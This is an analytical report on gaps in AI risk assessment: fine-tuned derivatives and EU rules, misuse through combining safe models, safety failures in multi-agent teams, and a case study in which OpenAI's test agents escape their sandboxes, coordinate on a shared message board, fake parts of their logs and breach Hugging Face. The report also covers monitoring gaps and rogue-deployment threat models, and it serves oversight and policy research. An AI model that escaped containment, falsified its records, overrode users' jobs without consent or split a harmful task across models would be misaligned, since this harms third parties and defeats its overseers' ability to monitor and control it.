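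These scores also don't measure how well the cuts survive fine-tuning. To find out, Moonshot or an outside tester could train the released model on the kind of material the company removed, then record how much training it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. If a few thousand examples are enough, the cuts mostly protect against people who use the model unmodified. If it takes millions of dollars, the cuts also stop most attackers who would fine-tune the model, although they could still use DeepSeek's.

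### Who is responsible under EU rules

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it. A company that modifies the model can become a provider too, but rarely does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only when the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

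The law firm Freshfields describes a fallback for modifiers who can't find out or estimate that figure. For a model in the Act's highest risk class, Freshfields explains, they should use a third of 10^25 operations instead. Narrow fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples averaged 500 tokens each, training a model with 200 billion parameters on them would take:

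6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18 operations

The threshold is more than 900,000 times higher. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much work went into a modification, but a poor measure of how dangerous the result is.

A stricter reading may be possible. The law firm CMS, in its *General-purpose AI models*, says the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is only an indication. An uncensored copy might meet that test even if it took very little computing to make. However, the Commission's FAQ seems to treat the figure as a fixed cut-off, so anyone whose modification falls below it has good reason to assume that they are not a provider.

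According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), those who cross the threshold must comply with the provider's obligations only for their modification. The law firm also advises keeping track of small changes, since these could add up to a new model.

Further training by the original developer, by contrast, always counts as part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines. K3.1 Pro would apparently count as the same model as K3, although its hacking score is more than twice as high. The developer remains responsible throughout, and under the EU Code it must update its assessment when further training materially changes what the model can do.

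So for most fine-tuned copies, nobody has a provider's duty to assess the specific change. The original developer must consider modification in general, and other parts of the AI Act may apply to the product the customer builds. These rules are unlikely to restrain someone who modifies a model to commit a crime.

### Which copies to test

Developers object that they can't assess every derivative, and they are right. There may be thousands, and many don't exist yet when the developer makes its decision. But an attacker chooses which modification to make, so for misuse the assessor mainly needs to know the most dangerous copy that someone could make on a given budget. With C for the capability of a modified model, that is:

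worst case(budget) = max C(model after change *m*), over all changes *m* that cost no more than the budget

A developer can estimate this by starting with the cheapest harmful change. For an open-weight model, that usually means removing the refusals, then repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the modified model. The next step might be a LoRA add-on trained on a few thousand public examples, followed by the kind of expensive training that OpenAI tried. If the cheapest change produces a dangerous model, the developer can skip the rest, because nearly all attackers could afford that change.

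Like other capability tests, this one gives only a lower bound, because someone may later find a more harmful change. The developer can't then recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Decoder quotes AISI as calling the growing hacking abilities of open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Accidental damage needs to be tested differently, because nobody is choosing the worst copy. The developer would need a sample of ordinary customers' fine-tuned copies, such as those trained for customer service, medical advice or code, and would repeat its safety tests on each. A company that runs a fine-tuning service already hosts its customers' copies and could test them automatically before switching them on. For open-weight models, much of this work falls to whoever does the fine-tuning. The email company could ask its agent the same safety questions before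 and after training, and add some that look like the old customer emails used in the training.

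## Several models or agents working together

Developers mostly assess models one at a time, but people often combine them in pipelines, where each model or agent does part of a task. A pipeline may still fail an assessment even if every model in it passes its own. In experiments, pairs of models have completed harmful tasks that each model refused or usually failed alone, and teams of agents have built less safe software than a single agent running on the same model. The size of the effect varies a lot and is close to zero in some pairings and settings.

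### A worked example

Suppose two companies test their models on the same harmful task, and a model passes if it completes the task less than half the time. Model A is very capable but refuses the task, so it scores 0% and passes. The task includes hard but harmless subtasks, which A solves 90% of the time when asked to do them separately. Model B refuses nothing, but it is weaker and completes the whole task only 5% of the time, so it passes too.

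Now suppose one person uses both. If B can assemble A's answers into the finished whole 80% of the time, the pair's success rate is:

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

Neither company's results include the 90% or the 80%. A's developer measured how its model responds to the whole task, and B's developer measured what its model can do without help. Repeating these tests would not measure what the two models can do together. Nobody has to trick A into breaking its rules, and its refusals work as intended.

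The 72% figure assumes that A has a 90% chance of getting all the subtasks right and that B has an 80% chance of assembling the answers. If there were three subtasks and A had an independent 90% chance on each, the pair would succeed 0.9³ × 0.8 ≈ 58% of the time. If B could assemble the answers only 10% of the time, the pair would succeed 9% of the time and pass the test. If B could already complete the whole task alone 60% of the time, adding A would raise the success rate by only 12 percentage points, and B would have failed its own assessment without A.

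Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case involves three capabilities, two of which together unlock the third. Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating agents as abstract computing machines. These proofs rule out a general guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, but experiments are needed to measure how often the problem occurs and how bad it is.

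### Misuse of combinations of safe models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) seems to be the first experimental demonstration. It paired strong models that refuse harmful requests (OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3) with six weaker open models that mostly comply. The tasks were writing code with a deliberate security hole, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to turn simulated users against a politician.

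As a control, they also had each language model do all the parts of a task by itself. This separates the benefit of combining two models from the benefit of breaking up the task. The table compares some of the pairs with the best result that either member achieved alone:

| Task | Pair | Best alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% |
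| Insecure code | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Insecure code | Llama 2 13B and Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 30.0% |

The Llama 2 70B result is close to the worked example, since each model looks safe alone but the pair succeeds over 40% of the time. Llama 2 13B gained much less, presumably because it was too weak to make good use of a stronger model's work. Mistral and Mixtral were hardly safe on their own, since each succeeded about a quarter of the time.

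The programming and hacking tasks were synthetic, and another language model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a few misjudged answers could not explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to get the strong models to break their rules directly, which might have been easier for an attacker than combining models on some of these tasks.

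Newer models show the same pattern, and success again depends on the weaker partner. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) looked at hacking exercises that a leading model refused and a smaller open model failed alone. Together, some pairs completed more than half of these exercises (8 of 14 in one case), while others completed 2 of 21 or none of 22.

Combining models matters less when a model that doesn't refuse is already good at the task. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on safe and unsafe cybersecurity requests. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but the three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59 to 64% of the unsafe requests without help. For requests like these, an assessor who tested the open models alone would have found most of the danger. The gap in ability between the best model that refuses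 and the best one that doesn't is therefore a rough guide to where testing combinations is worth the money. This gap should be largest for the hardest tasks.

### Teams with no attacker

Combinations can also fail when nobody intends harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* divides these failures into miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

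*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a shared goal. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, one agent acted as project manager, divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

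One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, because the budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, so staying within it meant missing at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to favour.

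With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Another task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation but attracts many views, and these goals also conflict. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested teams only on the news task would have picked Mythos Preview as the safest model for a team, even though it had by far the largest gap on the sepsis task.

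#### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. To measure it, they had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether the agent:

- ran the finished program on real data
- saw that it was missing sepsis patients
- tried to fix the problem, left it to another agent, or argued that it didn't need fixing

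The model had to quote the transcript to support each of these labels. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they did notice.

The researchers then checked how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

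Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for one task and a weak one for the other. Even the 84% doesn't prove causation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels despite the quotation rule.

Each coder's behaviour was often reasonable on its own. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and few companies would want a coder agent to rewrite other coders' work without being asked. If that agent were tested alone, staying within its module might well count as a success.

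#### Which remedies worked

Code review did not reliably close the gap, whether the coders, separate reviewers or the manager did it, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

Two other changes worked better. One was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to edit any file. The other was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This table shows the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, pooled across the five models:

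| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The specification and lead together did better than a single agent on sepsis, and recovered about two-thirds of the single agent's advantage on news. The lead alone barely helped on news, so a company that copied only the lead might gain very little.

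The researchers also had single agents and teams of 11 or 12 write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and some with unethical ones, such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models. All of these results come from Claude models, and the jobs were designed to force a choice between safety and business goals, so teams may do less badly on jobs where the two don't conflict.

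### One agent for each user

Agents may also work for different people. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, several users needed the same limited resource. The researchers compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four settings:

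- researchers sharing an overnight budget of tokens for their computing jobs
- programmers who each want a fix merged before a software release, with too little time to test them all
- urgent patients trying to get appointments at a fully booked clinic
- personal assistants arranging a group meal or trip

Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. For Claude Opus 5, the team whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result in the token-budget setting, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The team achieved 81% and the coordinator 92% in the software-release setting, and 70.5% and 84.3% in the clinic setting. In the personal-assistant setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

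The causes differed. With the token budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better group results, so a high group score could hide behaviour that users would object to.

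In the personal-assistant setting, the main problem seems to have been timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message was in that agent's context before it ordered in only 47 to 67% of runs. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 45.5%. Letting only a lead agent place the order fixed 47.4%, hardly better than a rerun, although a lead had clearly helped with the token budget.

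More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, where agents could also see shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams successfully booked 81.0% of patients when they couldn't message each other, against 69.5% in comparable runs when they could. Teams sometimes did about as well as the coordinator. When patients gave all their information in one call, GPT-5.6-terra teams succeeded 89.6% of the time, against 89.9% for the coordinator. With better booking instructions, Opus 5 teams scored higher than the coordinator, at 95.3%, though the coordinator's score is from runs without those instructions.

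People with competing interests may not want to share a coordinating agent. But the comparison shows how much a group loses when its agents coordinate badly, even though the models could easily handle each request on its own.

### Why a per-model threshold misses these failures

A capability threshold applies to one model's score, but in the worked example the danger is in the two models' combined score of 72%. A company could lower its limit from 50% to 10% and each model would still pass.

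One way to include combinations is to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do. For a new model *m*, that is:

added risk = worst case(available models plus *m*) − worst case(available models)

The "worst case" is the highest success rate anyone could get from any combination of the models. If B is already on the market, the worst case is 5%, and releasing A raises it to 72%. If A comes out first, its developer can correctly report that it adds nothing, because the worst case stays at 0% until B appears and raises it to 72%. A's assessment is then out of date, even though A hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model against new releases for as long as it is available.

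Even this formula doesn't cover the failures that happen without an attacker. The single agent and the nine-agent team in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model, so any per-model test would give them the same score, but their safety scores differed by up to 59 points.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of how agents are grouped. Each of 216 agents, in 24 groups of nine, had to choose where to send a request, and each prompt contained a random number. The experiment used the same set of prompts in two arrangements. In the first, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the second, they saw nine different numbers. Almost the same number of agents chose option A in each arrangement (160 and 158). But when the numbers differed within groups, the mix of choices allowed nine of the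 24 groups to complete all eight of their jobs. Because both arrangements used the same prompts, testing the agents one by one could not have revealed any difference between them.

The EU Code's capability tiers also apply to single models, so a developer could report a failure by a team of models or agents without changing its release decision.

### Who could assess combinations across companies

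To assess misuse, the developer of a closed model can, by itself, download the best open-weight models and test its own model together with each of them. Pairs of closed models are harder to test because neither company controls the other's model. If an attacker splits the work between the two models, each company also sees only its own share of the requests. A government body with access to both models, such as AISI, could test the pair.

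For ordinary deployments, the answer depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Who can test the whole system |
| --- | --- |
| One organisation runs all the agents | That organisation |
| Several organisations' agents meet under agreed rules | The organisations jointly, if the rules provide for it |
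| Agents meet strangers on the open internet | Nobody |

Suppose the company with the email agent starts receiving refund requests from customers' own agents. The company can test its agent, but it can't inspect the customers' agents or copy them into a test environment. The agents may use the same word differently. If a customer's agent marks a refund as "authorised" because the customer asked for it, the email agent might take this to mean that a manager approved it. Each agent would be acting correctly given its own meaning of the word, so testing either one alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

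Reid and colleagues call this a "joint evaluation gap". They prefer to solve it with an agreement requiring everyone involved to take part in tests in a shared environment. They compare such agreements to international aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators but follows one set of rules. Without an agreement, a company can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, for example from copies of its own agents. This is cheaper but less reliable, because the imitations reflect the company's assumptions about how other people's agents will behave.

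The report draws these proposals from existing research and doesn't measure how many failures joint testing would catch. Joint testing could also expose a company's trade secrets or weaknesses to competitors, so companies may not volunteer for it unless a regulator, a marketplace or a large customer requires it.

### The number of combinations

Developers can reasonably object that there are too many combinations to test. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, before anyone varies the tools or the division of work. The tests also take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. At that rate, one such run for each of the 1,225 pairs would take about 4 trillion tokens, and the researchers normally ran each scenario 20 times because chance affects the results so much.

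A common reply is that assessors can sample a few typical arrangements. This works fairly well for misuse, because an attacker wants the best combination and assessors can narrow the search for it. Jones and colleagues tested 15 pairs of weak and strong models on the insecure-code task. Claude 3 Opus was the best strong partner for four of the five weak models, and was within the margin of error of the best for the fifth. Testing only the five pairs that included Opus would have found the most dangerous one.

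Testing a single pair of models would not have been enough. Mixtral scored highest of the weak models when working alone, so a tester with money for only one pair would probably have combined it with Opus and reported 31.3%. Mistral 7B scored almost the same alone but reached 49.7% with Opus. A developer releasing a new model should therefore test it with several of the best models that don't refuse, which might mean five or ten pairs instead of 1,225.

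Sampling gives weaker evidence about accidents. The two software jobs in *Aligning AI Teams* used the same team structure, yet Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one and the smallest on the other. Paliskara and colleagues also found that different settings needed different remedies. A sample of common team structures can reveal a failure and help compare remedies, but finding no failure in the sample is little evidence that a different job would have none.

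Software engineers have a more systematic way to choose a sample. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) mentions combinatorial interaction testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. For example, ten yes-or-no settings, such as whether agents can message each other and whether there is a safety lead, make 1,024 configurations. Six well-chosen configurations are enough to include every combination of values for any two settings. At 20 runs per configuration, testing takes 120 runs instead of 20,480. Testing only these six can miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once, and the method can't cover a setting that nobody listed.

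A company that deploys agents also has far fewer combinations to test than the developer of the underlying model. The email company may have only one pipeline, which it can test as it is and again after each change. It still has to sample the outside agents that its own agents will meet, and that sample goes out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of other agents and, six months later, competes with dozens for the same slots.

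## Models used inside the developer before release

Developers use their newest models before the public can, and they never release some of them. Most risk assessments start from a planned release, so they cover this internal use poorly or not at all. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

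### Why assessment waits for release

Developers have good reasons to assess a model just before its release. Release gives strangers access to the model, and some of them will try to misuse it. If the weights are published, the developer can't recall them. The release date is also public, so a regulator can check whether the assessment came first.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, reports that outside testers typically evaluate a version of the model through an external interface before deployment. They see little of how the developer itself uses the model.

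The schedule makes sense if a model can't harm outsiders until they can use it. That was a fair assumption when models only wrote text for staff to read, but an agent with tools can act on other computers while it is still in the laboratory. Adding up the risk over a model's whole life gives roughly:

total risk ≈ risk in training + risk in testing + risk in internal use + risk in public use

A release assessment mainly covers the risks of public use. Developers now train agents by having them carry out tasks on real computers, so a model can do damage before there is a finished version to test. If a company keeps a research model for internal use only, a release assessment never begins. Evaluations can also be dangerous, because testers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) draws this lesson from the Hugging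 Face breach, which happened during safety testing.

Everyday internal use adds to the risk. Companies let their agents write code, run experiments and monitor other models, sometimes with access to model weights or training systems. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect companies' internal models to be more capable than the public ones in most cases, and think the gap may grow.

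Release is still a sensible trigger for assessing some risks. An outsider who wants help with a weapon can't get it from an unreleased model without stealing the model or breaking into the company. Leaving out internal use matters most for accidents and for agents that act against their developer's wishes.

### What OpenAI's assessment left out

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents reached the internet anyway and looked for ways to pass their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions that no human directed.

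Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had considered that agents might reach the internet, so its threat model could represent an escape. According to its technical report, the controls on its test environment were partly meant to stop unauthorised network traffic, and the company had tested the sandbox. But the assessment either omitted or assumed reassuring values for several conditions that made this escape more likely and harder to stop.

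One was the model, which OpenAI began training in May or June along with other research models that it did not intend to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the breach, but the research model accounted for most of the activity. A careful release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have covered only the less active of the two models.

The tests also ran without three safeguards that are in place when customers use OpenAI's models: safety classifiers, a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and an automatic reviewer that can catch dangerous actions. OpenAI deliberately left out the classifiers because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

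That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can run without lowering a model's score. OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported less than 0.1% of traffic as unmonitored, and they use the case to show that high coverage of one kind of activity can leave a large gap in another. When a company reports 99.9% coverage, an assessor therefore needs to ask which activity the total includes.

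OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the system it had in July might have done less well.

The assessment also treated the agents as isolated from one another. Each had its own sandbox, but they all fetched software packages from one internal service, where they found they could leave each other messages. Around 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. As with the teams of agents in the previous section, testing one agent alone could not have shown what they would do together.

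The exercises also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An assessor who listed only the models and their sandboxes would have missed the effect of giving persistent agents tasks they couldn't finish.

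OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage, the company opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the staff who decided to restart them had an outdated understanding of what the agents could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

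Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that one of Meta's models did something similar. At both companies, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access.

### A hundredfold difference

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness (scaffold) and system prompt.

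This scaffold effect is much larger than any in the earlier experiments. An assessor who tested only the finished product could greatly underestimate the danger inside the company, and one who looked only at the July tests would overestimate the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users.

How much protection the production setup would have given depends on the two underlying rates, and OpenAI's account gives only the ratio between them. Suppose that one run in 100 leads to an attempt without the production setup, that one in 10,000 does with it, and that a company launches 20,000 independent runs. The expected number of attempts falls from 200 to 2, but the chance of at least one is still:

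1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If the original rate were one in a million, the same hundredfold cut would lower the chance of any attempt from about 2% to 0.02%. So depending on the original rate, the cut might nearly eliminate the problem or barely affect whether an incident happens. The runs in July were also not independent, because agents told each other what they had found and one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

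OpenAI has since changed what triggers its monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule depends on what the model can do and what it is doing, so it covers models that OpenAI never plans to release.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California, Illinois and New York have laws requiring developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena find that all three define the term identically. Only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legal question for OpenAI was therefore about California, but the answer also matters for similar incidents in the other two states from 2027.

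The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists four kinds of critical safety incident: some kinds of unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three because they require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here.

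The deception category has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them. Arnold and Llerena find arguments on both sides:

| Condition | Why the incident might meet it | Why it might not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, without trying to hide it |
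| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking in a sandbox, not an attack on a real company | The incident still took place during a hacking evaluation |
| It demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models carried out a real attack on their own | Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and most gains in capability raise risk somewhat |

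They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. When their article came out in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local has since reported, based on the outside investigation, that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception easier to argue, though a lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the faked logs were meant to fool the test's scoring system, not the company's oversight. The new evidence does not settle whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

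The exclusion in SB 53 covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* seems to overstate it in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". That statement is the best available guide to how the state applies its law, but a court could disagree. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the incident.

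Europe's rules have a similar gap. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the EU's AI Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

Under a duty to report, the state might not have learned of the breach much sooner. California allows 15 days to report and Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and OpenAI went public the day after it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. A report would also have contained little detail, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. A broader duty would have mattered more in late May, when agents first reached the internet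 without permission and OpenAI still had more than six weeks to prevent the breach.

Arnold and Llerena propose making companies report events that would change a government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, even if no one has been hurt. They also want laws to depend less on deployment and to cover models the public can't use. SB 53 already requires developers to assess internal use but lets them choose the method. Arnold and Llerena warn that under such rules, a company that has to report only what its assessments find can reduce its obligations by looking less carefully, unless a rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments.

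In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be one of OpenAI's motives, but the rules could still be worth having.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

Before the incident, some evaluators had begun to move away from timing their assessments to model releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The unit of assessment is the company, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than for each new model.

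Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could become public, and then published one report on all four.

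The threat model concerns a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would leave them an opportunity. The assessment therefore covers the company's own permissions and oversight, which a test of the model alone would leave out.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The events of July fit that forecast fairly well, as OpenAI's agents pursued an unauthorised project for days before the company noticed, and it could then stop them. But the agents had started out in tests that OpenAI launched, so the incident isn't a clean example of what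 METR described.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. However, no company had the right to approve the final publication, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

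### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They usually work in the developer's offices, where they can examine its systems, read its documents and question its staff.

METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's oversight of its internal agents. It described some of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that access can reveal causes that outside testing would miss, though it comes from one short exercise.

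METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, then investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May. The investigators also did not examine the company's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. They could therefore report on how the agents behaved, but not on why the company had failed to stop them.

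The table compares these exercises with the arrangement that Charnock and colleagues recommend:

| Assessment | Scope | Access | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's report on four companies | Risk from agents used internally | Best internal models and non-public information | Four-week assessment window |
| METR at Anthropic | Part of the system for monitoring internal agents | One evaluator working on site | Three weeks |
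| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Three investigators and about 1,300 transcripts, but no use of the main model | Six days on site |
| GovAI's proposal | Monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment | Equal to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Continuous, with a public report at least every three months |

In a GovAI paper published on 21 September, Charnock and colleagues argue that the findings from a fixed visit soon go out of date, because companies keep changing their models, tools and permissions. They compare a continuous presence of evaluators to inspection in other industries, such as nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. Under the proposal, the evaluators would keep editorial control over their reports, and the developer could remove only narrowly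 defined sensitive information. Serious problems that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, argued on 29 September that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators.

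Apollo Research is right about the timing. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run that contributed to the research model, and a test scheduled for release would have come too late, or not at all. Apollo gives another argument for reviewing training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs than outsiders can, but says that looking for scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one specialist team could use those skills at several companies.

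It's less certain that embedded evaluators would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's own staff had the access they needed and saw the agents' activity in May. An outsider might have taken it more seriously, or might have missed it. The case for embedding is therefore stronger if evaluators can also raise concerns beyond the team that runs the tests, as GovAI proposes.

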